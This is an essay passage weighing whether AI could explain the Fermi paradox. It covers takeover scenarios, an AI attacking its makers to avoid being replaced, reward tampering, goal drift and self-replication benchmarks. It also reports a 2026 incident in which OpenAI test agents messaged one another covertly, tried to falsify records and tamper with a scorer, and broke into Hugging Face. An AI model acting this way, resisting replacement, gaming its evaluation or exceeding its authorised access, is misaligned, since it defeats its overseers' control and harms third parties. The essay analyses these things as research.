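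The interval may not have begun on Earth. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. The interval's start is harder to date if the disaster is a war, because people can put even a weak system in charge of something dangerous.

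Other civilizations might go through these stages in a different order. A species with clumsy hands, or a small population, might automate its mines and factories long before it built an AI capable enough to threaten it. It would then skip the interval. Even if only one civilization in 10,000 did this, 10,000 of Garrett's 100 million would reach self-sufficient machines without running the risk.

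### Why would an AI strike too early?

AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals wouldn't kill everyone while it still needed people to keep it running. It would first have to be sure that it could replace its whole supply chain, and it couldn't be sure without trying. People would notice such an attempt much more easily than a lie about its intentions, because a chip factory is hard to run in secret.

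An AI might not have to do anything secret, though. Cotra expects companies to automate chip-making and power supply as fast as they can, for profit, so an AI could wait while its makers built everything it needed.

An AI could also take control and keep people on as workers, so a takeover during the dangerous interval needn't end in silence. Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't stand for it. A comment on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI that had taken control for good would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

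An AI without long-term goals has less reason to wait before attacking, but AI Impacts notes that it also has less reason to attack at all, because it gains little by collecting power and resources. The remaining possibilities are something like murder-suicide, which people sometimes commit, or a person giving an AI a destructive task that it carries out without regard to what happens next.

A far-sighted AI might also be in a hurry, for example if it expects its makers to replace it next month with a system that has different goals. If it thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack it launches now, and no chance of achieving its goals if it waits, attacking is the better choice. This seems to me the most plausible reason for a capable AI to destroy a civilization it still needs.

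But some of the AIs that took this risk would survive. If all of Garrett's 100 million civilizations died in this way, and one AI in a thousand survived its attack, there would be 100,000 populations of machines in the Galaxy. For this scenario to be the Great Filter, the AIs would have to be right that an attack was worth the risk, even though almost none of them survived it.

A commenter on Walton's post suggests that every civilization may first build AI that copies its makers' skills well enough to destroy them but still sometimes makes things up, especially in unfamiliar situations. A planet without its makers would be very unfamiliar, and one of these errors would eventually destroy the AI too. The commenter calls this pure speculation. It would also require that AIs built by species with nothing else in common share the same flaw, and that no surviving AI could ever correct it.

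### Survivors and later species

If some of the makers survive, their civilization may get another chance. But the survivors would be more vulnerable than before, and RAND's team warns that the next natural catastrophe might kill them. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that past cataclysms on Earth might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today.

Such events are rare, however. Based on the estimate of natural extinction risk that Bailey cites, the chance of humanity dying out over 10,000 years is at most about 51 per cent, and probably less than about 11 per cent. It took roughly that long to get from the first farms to computers. Our ancestors lived with these risks in small, scattered groups, much as survivors would.

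Survivors would face new problems, such as a poisoned landscape or a lack of coal and oil within reach of simple tools. They would also have advantages, including cities full of refined metal and perhaps some books. Nobody knows whether the advantages would outweigh the problems, but even a million-year delay in rebuilding would be short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

A civilization that recovers will probably build AI again and face the same danger. Let e be its chance of getting through each time, and r the chance that it recovers after a failure. Adding up the chances of succeeding at the first attempt, the second and so on gives

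e / (1 − r × (1 − e))

If civilizations had the 82 per cent chance from the example above, and a 90 per cent chance of recovering after each failure, 98 per cent would eventually get through. If the chance of success were only 1 per cent each time, recovery would raise the overall chance to about 9 per cent. Recovery makes less difference if AI is almost always fatal. When e is very small, a 90 per cent chance of recovery multiplies the chance of success by ten, so 7 in 10 billion would become 7 in a billion.

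Even if all the makers died, another intelligent species might evolve. On Earth, complex cells, animals and fairly large brains would already exist. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, and Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Mills and colleagues suggest that some evolutionary steps look unique only because the first organisms to take them crowded out the rest. If intelligence is one of those steps, our extinction would make room for a successor.

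Extreme heating might kill the other large animals too, and some planets would have little time left for intelligence to evolve again. Intelligence may also hardly ever evolve, even among animals with big brains, but that would contradict Garrett's optimistic figure of one suitable planet in ten producing a technical civilization. The more easily intelligence evolves, the more likely a planet that has lost one civilization is to produce another.

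## Whether a surviving AI might stay home or expand unseen

If an AI outlived its makers, the sky would look empty only if the AI stayed in its home system or spread unnoticed. But it would be odd for an AI aggressive enough to wipe out its makers to be content with one planet.

An AI could still kill its makers and then stay home. It might kill them only because they could switch it off, and have no use for anything they owned. In other proposals, the machines never harm anyone and have no reason to travel. But to explain the silence, whatever keeps the machines at home has to work on nearly all of them for billions of years.

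### Machines that are easily satisfied

Developers train many AI systems with rewards. A program scores what the system does, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. A capable system might discover that the quickest way to a high score is to take over the computer that records it. Researchers call this reward tampering, and the wireheading that a commenter suggested to Lewis is an extreme form of it. Once the score reached its maximum, the system would only have to keep it there. Its developers might reset the score or cut the power, so it would have a motive to kill them. After that, it might need only a small power station.

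Whether that would be enough depends on how far ahead the machine plans. If its goal is to keep the score high for as long as possible, it will have to deal with asteroids and eventually with the ageing of its star, and more resources would help with both. But suppose it discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each year of delay. A reward due in 1,000 years would then be worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one 23,000th, of the same reward today, so a disaster that far off would hardly affect its choices. Any reward from reaching other stars would also be heavily discounted, because even the nearest is more than 400 years away at 1 per cent of the speed of light.

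It is harder to explain how such a machine would come to destroy a civilization. Most systems that tampered with their rewards would start while they were still weak. They would stop doing their jobs, and their makers would notice and change the design. A dangerous system would have to wait until nobody could correct it. It would need to be patient enough to plan over years or decades, but not so patient that it cared what happened in a few thousand years. Some AIs might fall into that range, but there is no obvious reason why nearly all would.

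An AI that wanted only a fixed amount of something, such as a million paperclips, might not stop once it had them. It could have miscounted, and some of the paperclips may rust. If it wants to be as sure as possible of having a million, it can always build another counter or another guard. It would stop only if it accepted some level of confidence, say 99 per cent, as good enough. Engineers could perhaps build an AI that did, but with such limited ambitions it would also have less reason to kill them.

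### Machines that break down

*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a different kind of defect. An AI's goal might change whenever the AI examined it. The goal might also contradict itself. For example, a machine that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would keep spending resources to exchange one for another. Or the AI might learn something that made its goal meaningless. If engineers who believed heat was a fluid told a machine to collect as much of the fluid as it could, it isn't clear what the machine should do when it discovered that no such fluid exists.

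Most AIs with these faults would crash or do nothing useful, and their makers would try to repair them. Before arriving at designs that work, the makers might build some that could become very powerful without ever becoming stable. One of those could destroy its makers and itself. The author adds that humans also gain power by general reasoning despite serious flaws, and that AI is a natural step for any advancing civilization, whereas not every civilization would threaten itself with nuclear weapons.

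A commenter objected that the AI could launch self-replicating probes before it broke down. The probes could be simple machines that never changed, so they would keep spreading after the AI had failed. The author replied that the AI might fail before it could launch any. Each change it made to itself could leave it less stable, and it would probably acquire nuclear weapons or destructive nanotechnology long before it could build such a probe. Any probe capable of settling a new system might also be complex enough to develop the same fault.

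The commenter found it implausible that the defect would make all 100,000 AIs fail before launching a probe, while the author wouldn't have been too surprised. If the AIs' fates are independent, the chance that all 100,000 fail is at least even only if each has no more than about a 7 in a million chance of launching a probe.

The commenter also suggested that some of the makers would survive the AI's collapse and could travel to the stars without it. Even machines that could copy themselves in space but couldn't fly between stars might drift from comet to comet. The commenter roughly estimated that they could fill the Galaxy this way in about a billion years. If so, machines could spread far without anything we would call a motive.

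### Machines with no urge to expand

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio think that machines may not want to expand. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they suggest that inorganic intelligence might overtake humans in one or two centuries and last for billions of years, possibly in deep space rather than on planets. They don't think this makes the Fermi paradox much worse. They expect natural selection, which favoured the fittest among our ancestors, to play no part in the evolution of machines, so machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might instead lead quiet, contemplative lives.

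But natural selection acts on anything that copies itself, living or not, if the copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies they make. Machines could check each copy against the original to prevent this, but checking becomes slow over interstellar distances. A machine 1,000 light years from home would have to wait 2,000 years for a reply, and might have to adapt to local materials in the meantime.

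This objection applies only to machines that already copy themselves, because selection can't shape the others. Selection gives a single machine that never makes a copy no reason to start. Instrumental convergence might, since more resources would be useful to a machine whether or not it evolved. Rees and Livio could still be right about many individual AIs. But they claim only that machines need not expand, and explaining the silence would require that practically none do.

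The astrophysicist Sergey Popov gives a reason AI might stay home in a 2026 article, which the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev describes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov argues that civilizations become too complex for their biological members to manage, so they delegate more and more decisions to AI. If a civilization wanted to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would drop the plan. A civilization that kept to that decision permanently would have met Hanson's filter even if nobody died, because the filter includes permanent bans on colonization.

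Popov's argument works well for crewed missions. The United States stopped sending people to the Moon in 1972, after it had won the race to get there. But rationality concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it has. An AI that wants to study life around a nearby star, or to survive the death of its own star, can rationally send a probe.

### Machines that remain tools

In Dougan's account, machines stop because no one is left to use them. In his main projection, human fertility settles at about 1.35 births per woman, leaving about 10 million people around 2550 and 10,000 around 3000. If it settles at 0.6, the figure he gives for Korea, the population falls to 10,000 in about 2434. Machines would do more of the work as the population shrank, but he thinks they would remain tools because they would never become conscious. He treats the silence from space as evidence that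 they don't, since he expects conscious machines would be colonizing the Galaxy.

He relies on two claims, that conscious machines would expand and that unconscious ones would not. If the first is true, and many alien civilizations have built advanced machines, the silence suggests that none of the machines became conscious. But the silence doesn't support the second claim, which he needs to explain why the machines stop. The first claim is also uncertain, because a conscious machine might prefer the contemplative life that Rees and Livio describe.

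The second claim confuses consciousness with goal-directedness. Algae spread across oceans and, as far as anyone knows, are not conscious. A machine could likewise find ore, build a copy of itself and correct its mistakes without being conscious. A tool can also keep working after its user dies. If everyone on a planet died the day after launching a self-replicating probe, the probe would still reach its destination and start building.

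Makers who were slowly dying out would have centuries to launch such probes, and an obvious reason to do so. The decline would also have to include everyone. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of 10 billion belonged to a community that grew by 1 per cent a year. If its children stayed and had families of the same size, the community would number 10 billion after about 460 years. Dougan argues that evolution leads species at the top of the food chain to have fewer offspring, but evolution would also favour whichever families kept having children.

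### Waiting for a colder universe

Machines might also be waiting. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals lie dormant through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the computer's heat. The background radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin. As the universe expands, that temperature will halve in about 11 billion years, and the same energy will then allow twice as many erasures. After more than a trillion years, the gain could reach a factor of about 10³⁰. An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore save its energy and go dormant.

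Ivliev divides objections to the hypothesis into thermodynamics and opportunity cost. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel raised the thermodynamic objection in 2019, pointing out that a computer doesn't have to dump its disorder into the background radiation. The universe still contains enormous amounts of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer disorder to it now, at a rate that doesn't improve with waiting.

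Stars also keep burning while the AI waits. The Sun turns more than 4 million tonnes of matter into light every second. An AI that wanted to save fuel for the distant future would have to collect that energy or stop the stars from releasing it, then guard what it saved. That gives it good reason to expand before going dormant, so dormancy doesn't explain why we see nothing.

### Ivliev's case for interstellar backups

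Ivliev agrees with Popov that an AI may have no use for a galactic empire, but asks why it would refuse to keep a backup at another star. He is thinking of civilizations that have passed a threshold he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning that their machines can maintain and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He lists six requirements:

- AI that can plan and manage distant operations for long periods without constant supervision
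- robots that can build, maintain and salvage equipment, and do some repairs on themselves
- the ability to turn local ice, metals and rock into useful supplies
- factories away from the home planet that can make or refurbish at least some critical parts
- computers and archives that can run for centuries on local energy
- probes with a meaningful chance of reaching nearby stars

This threshold is much lower than surrounding a star with collectors, and reaching it doesn't require machines that can copy themselves perfectly. Humanity has robotic probes and has tested ways to use material from the Moon and Mars, but it has no off-planet system that can keep repairing itself without supplies from Earth. Ivliev guesses that the threshold is 50 to 200 years away.

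Beyond the threshold, he argues, a backup is worth having if

pV > c

- p is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would end a civilization confined to one place, or send it back to the start.
- V is the value that the civilization puts on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage.
- c is the cost of the backup programme, as a share of the civilization's total energy budget.

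V and c must be on the same scale to be compared. Suppose V is 1, meaning that the civilization would give its whole energy budget to avoid being lost, and p is one in a thousand. Launching a 10-kilogram probe every year at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a budget of 10¹⁶ watts, the low end of the range Ivliev gives for a civilization that can use a planet's energy. The benefit, pV, is then about 7 million times c. Even if engines, factories and failed launches multiplied c by a million, the programme would still be worthwhile.

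Ivliev says that a cautious civilization needs only a nonzero p and a finite V. This is slightly too strong, because pV must still exceed c and a backup may fail. If q is the chance that the programme preserves what the civilization values, the condition should be pqV > c. But c is so small that his conclusion still holds for most agents that care about the distant future.

Some agents would stay home. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal may gain nothing from a copy with a high score at another star, so its V is zero. An AI that heavily discounts the future has a V close to zero. John Smart's transcension hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilizations turn inward towards ever denser computing, is a harder case. Ivliev replies that such a civilization could spend nearly all its energy at home and a tiny fraction on backups. It would forgo the backups only if a local catastrophe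 were impossible or if it didn't value its own long-term survival.

Ivliev's condition leaves out the danger from the backup itself. The AI at home would be slow to notice if a copy 100 light years away changed, and the copy might become a rival. If d is the expected loss from such rivals, the condition becomes pqV > c + d, and d could be far larger than c. An AI that killed its makers to keep control would have particular reason to worry about rivals, so this is its most convincing motive for staying home.

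Ivliev expects AIs to limit the risk with controlled replication, local checks and built-in stopping rules, or to send probes that can't replicate at all. An AI that stayed home would still face a milder version of the same problem, because to last for billions of years it would have to keep replacing its hardware and software without letting its goals change. If it could do that, it might also be able to build a copy it could trust.

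### Expansion that is hard to see

The probes in Ivliev's account would be light, spend most of their time dormant, seldom communicate, and use only small amounts of local material. Some might carry genomes or embryos instead of settlers. Their makers would have reasons to keep them discreet, such as avoiding waste and leaving living worlds undisturbed. Ivliev estimates that there might be up to a billion probes after a few million years. At 10 kilograms each, a billion would together weigh only 10 million tonnes, about as much as one asteroid 200 metres across. Existing searches would almost certainly have missed them.

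Ivliev would look for small, inactive artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. He also suggests searching other star systems for unexplained light on the night sides of planets, unnatural patterns of dust and life-bearing planets that look engineered.

But he thinks the silence exists because no old civilization close enough to reach us ever passed his threshold. This puts the filter before the threshold, and he accepts that AI disasters may be part of it. He considers quiet expansion by hidden machines possible but a poor general explanation, because every machine would have to stay below our detection limits.

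That objection also weakens Ivliev's prediction that expansion will be quiet. He argues that civilizations have different values, so we shouldn't expect all of them to refuse to expand. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect all those that expand to do it quietly. Among many expanding AIs, a few might want as much computing power as they could get, which would produce a great deal of waste heat.

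More advanced technology might hide some of the other signs, as Garrett argues in proposing a detection window. Naked Science's *Нейросетевое ускорение заподозрили в обнулении шансов на открытие внеземных цивилизаций* traces the idea to Carl Sagan, who in the 1970s put the limit of detection at technology about a thousand years beyond ours. But unfamiliar technology would do less to hide the waste heat of machines that use much of a galaxy's starlight.

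### One exception is enough

Any proposal that a surviving AI would stay home must account for exceptions. Ivliev argues that even if most advanced civilizations refuse to expand, a few may want to do so to survive a local disaster or study other worlds, and that one old civilization could seed a large region within millions of years.

In 1933 the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested that aliens avoid us because we are still too primitive. Naked Science compares this to the way people keep away from North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, where contact with the inhabitants is illegal. But a missionary went there in 2018 despite the ban, and the islanders killed him with arrows. A rule against visiting Earth would also have to stop every alien willing to break it.

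Competition makes the exceptions matter more. Suppose that 1,000 AIs outlive their makers, and 999 stay in their home systems while one eventually settles 100 billion other systems. Nearly every system with machines in it would then contain descendants of that one AI. The descendants that copied themselves fastest would soon outnumber the rest.

A defender of the silent AI can reply that the first powerful AI on a planet might suppress all its rivals, which would make an expanding AI much less likely to arise on that planet. Suppose a civilization would otherwise build 1,000 advanced AIs, each with a one in a thousand chance of wanting to expand. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. If the first AI takes control and prevents all the others, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

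A tendency for AIs to stay home does little to explain a silent galaxy. If only 0.1 per cent of Garrett's 100 million civilizations produced an expanding AI, there would still be 100,000 of them. An AI that controls its own planet can't stop AIs elsewhere without sending something to them. A commenter on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* imagines a predatory AI that infects others by broadcasting messages, so it wouldn't need ships. But we might detect the messages, and the infected AIs would extend the predator's reach to other stars.

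The AI that took control would also have to stay at home. If it had a one in a million chance of changing course in any million years, it would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so within 5 billion years. Among 100 million such AIs, about half a million would expand.

These numbers hold only if what happens to one AI is independent of what happens to the others. The objection would not apply to a cause that affected all of them alike. In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined a quirk of physics that makes a planet's first radio destroy the planet, and the original poster suggested a persuasive proof that an AI is safe, with a flaw that nobody notices. If there is a 10 per cent chance that some universal cause keeps every AI at home, the chance of seeing no expanding AIs is at least 10 per cent, however many civilizations there have been.

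A lack of ambition or curiosity is unlikely to be universal among AIs, since it would depend on how each species built its machines. Reward tampering is a better candidate for a universal cause, because it might follow from the way machines learn. But this explanation requires every species to train its most powerful machines with something like rewards, and practically every one of those machines to tamper with its rewards, kill its makers and then have no reason to expand into space.

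## How goal-directed current AI systems are, and what that implies

An AI might also never leave its home planet because it has no lasting goal. It could ruin a civilization while pursuing a short task, or through a series of errors, and then have no reason to build starships. How likely that is depends on whether AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe before it develops the kind of goal-directedness that would make other stars useful to it. The only evidence about this comes from AI systems on Earth.

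Researchers have mostly tested language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and developers then train them to follow instructions. A language model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser, and lets it work through many steps without help.

### Do they use the abilities they have?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure how much ability goes unused. Their formula compares a model's score with the score it would get by acting at random, and with the best score its abilities allow:

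GD = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

A model that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1, even if it does the task badly.

The experiments used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but a single reading was typically off by 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging ten readings would cut the error to about 0.25. Everitt and colleagues first checked how accurately each model measured a block when measuring was its only task. Then they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building them. A model whose towers averaged 16 centimetres would have a GD of one half if random towers averaged 15 and careful measuring would give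 17.

Most of the eight models, which came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, scored below 1 for goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

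Developers have since replaced all eight models. The test also covers only goals written in the instructions. Training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their output short, and a model that skimped on measurements may have been pursuing one of those. The test can't detect these unwritten aims, which are the ones that would matter once an AI's makers were dead.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a newer method, testing whether information about an agent's goal can be read from activity inside its network as well as from its behaviour. The agent handled intermediate goals and changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant things that looked like goals could still distract it.

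### Do they keep the same goal?

An AI that spread between stars would have to keep a goal for thousands of years. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could keep one through a long session of simulated share trading. The agent managed an investment fund with a goal such as keeping its companies' carbon emissions low, while news articles and emails pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit.

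The drift score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the agent spent in line with its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, scoring between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal".

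A second experiment looked for early signs that an AI might turn a means into an end. The agent's goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make money for that purpose and then switch back. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku all drifted substantially from the goal, and they drifted more after longer periods of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, including some with 64 rounds of trading for profit and more than 90,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) before the switch. In the hardest conditions, it kept a few shares that it should have sold.

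Arike and colleagues found signs that an agent that keeps pursuing money after it should have stopped seems to be copying its earlier behavior rather than starting to seek resources. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with a repeated meaningless sentence, models became more likely to fail at the real task as the number of repetitions increased. An equally long block of filler text had much less effect. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

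A machine whose last task was building copies of itself might keep building them out of habit. But habit is a weaker basis for expansion than a goal, because a machine acting out of habit won't solve new problems.

Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reuses their code and reports that pressure from the surrounding context can still undermine an agent's goal.

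### Do they fail in a consistent direction?

Picture two archers who both miss the centre of a target by 3 centimetres with every arrow. One always hits the same spot on the left, and the other hits the left and right equally often. Their average squared error is the same, 9, but the first archer's error is all bias, meaning that it is consistent, and the second's is all variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide the mistakes of AI models in this way:

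error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The first archer's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1. In the usual story of a misaligned superintelligence, the AI resembles the first archer and reliably achieves a goal its makers didn't intend.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this. When the team divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, accuracy was similar in both, but the mistakes in the longer half were less consistent. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer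 nearly every time it was asked one question about its own disconnection.

As models grew, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

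Hägele and colleagues infer from this that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the error is. Suppose a better model reduces bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1. Its total error falls from 10 to 2, while its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The better model is more incoherent by this measure, even though it would be much better at a task such as building a starship.

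The tests also had clear right answers, and the team saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers intended. Where such a gap exists, as with the hospital system that learned to leave patients off the record, Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would dominate as models improve.

### How long can they keep going?

Early results on long tasks were poor. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed after about 18 simulated days because it tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and later sent emails objecting that it was still being charged fees.

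Many AI agents still struggle to run a business over long periods. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tested five agents on a network of vending sites, where every restocking visit takes time and money. Four did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. That may reflect poor planning as much as weak goal-directedness, but an AI that lived without people would need to plan well and pursue its goals persistently.

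AI systems have improved quickly at tasks with a definite end. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, at the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. The figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* imply that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, while later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are nearer four months.

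A model with a 16-hour horizon completes 16-hour tasks about half the time, a success rate too low for any space programme. The horizon measures ability and persistence together, so it doesn't mean that the model forgets its goal after 16 hours. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of work, the model would complete a 160-hour task only about once in 1,000 attempts, though an agent that notices its mistakes can do better.

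The UK AI Security Institute also studied the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto new computers without permission, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. In its *RepliBench* (2025), the best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and the institute judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. Those models are now old, but even a perfect score would only show that an AI could spread across computers people had built. A self-replicating probe would also have to make its own computers.

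### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into that way.

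METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI, describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began communicating. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

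Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its codes, so any of them could have submitted the right one. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the one they expected. They tried to swap the programs for easier ones, falsify their own records and tamper with the scoring. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

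The agents had correctly recognized that the attack was outside their task. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals it had assigned. OpenAI had run the models with reduced safeguards. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards it uses in public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which METR's report calls the "highly-persistent internal model".

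CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

### Did the agents have an aim beyond the test?

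METR used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
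| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting in detail, and they warn that the AI they relied on made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents.

Most of these reasons relate to the test. Two-thirds of the agents showed an interest in infrastructure or login details, which fits instrumental convergence, but they mostly seem to have wanted these as a means to an end. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When the agents it had assigned to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The records they wanted to falsify were meant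 for the test's scorer.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that were likely to end their run or make their task impossible, because the other agents might learn something from the results. One agent hesitated while it still had a large computation budget, then reasoned that it already had almost no chance of passing. An agent with a lasting goal of its own would normally try to keep running.

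The group is harder to judge than its members. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which later organized much of the work. Agents also built shared tools and kept backups, so a project can outlast every agent that works on it. In this case the project was to cheat on a test, and we can't tell whether the agents would have found another project once they had passed. Most of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

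In the incident, the agents pursued a narrow task persistently and in an organized way, using means that nobody had authorized. They showed no lasting aim beyond the task, but this is only weak evidence that they had none. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### How narrow aims could lead to silence

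The attack suggests a way for AI to ruin a civilization and then fall silent. Far more capable agents with an equally petty aim, such as meeting a quarterly sales target, might take over power grids and communications because these are useful, and damage something that the civilization can't live without. Even if the machines could maintain themselves after the quarter ended, the sales target would give them no reason to travel to another star.

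This possibility could extend the dangerous interval, so far assumed to end when machines become self-sufficient. If they don't yet have far-reaching goals at that point, a disaster could still leave a silent planet until they do. Suppose machines become self-sufficient 10 years after AI becomes able to end a civilization, and develop far-reaching goals 20 years after that. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the share of civilizations that are destroyed and leave a silent planet would rise from about 10 per cent to 26 per cent.

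But a system with weak goals may also be bad at destroying civilizations. Suppose a permanent catastrophe takes 20 separate steps, and an erratic AI has a 50% chance of taking each one. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. An AI that consistently aims at the catastrophe will keep going until it succeeds. This is consistent with RAND's conclusion that extinction would require an AI with that objective.

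Accidents need fewer steps when people have already built most of the means of destruction, as they have with nuclear weapons. But the RAND team expected even an all-out nuclear war to leave survivors, who might rebuild.

AI could therefore be the Great Filter only under fairly narrow conditions. It must be persistent enough to ruin its makers permanently, but have no aims that last much longer than they do. The agents in July had roughly that combination of persistence and limited aims, but what they did was very far from ending a civilization.

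### Why the gap may not last

If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 2,000, about a year of full-time work, in 28 months. Trends like this can stop, and a year-long project is still far shorter than a 10,000-year voyage. But the period in which AI is dangerous and has no long-term aims could be short. Garrett's optimistic figures imply that no more than 7 in a billion civilizations get through. If the period lasted only five years, the risk of disaster would have to be about 98 per cent each year to keep survival that low.

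Everitt and colleagues note that developers have plenty of incentives to train models to be more goal-directed. Some are commercial, since an agent that finishes a job is worth more than one that gives up halfway.

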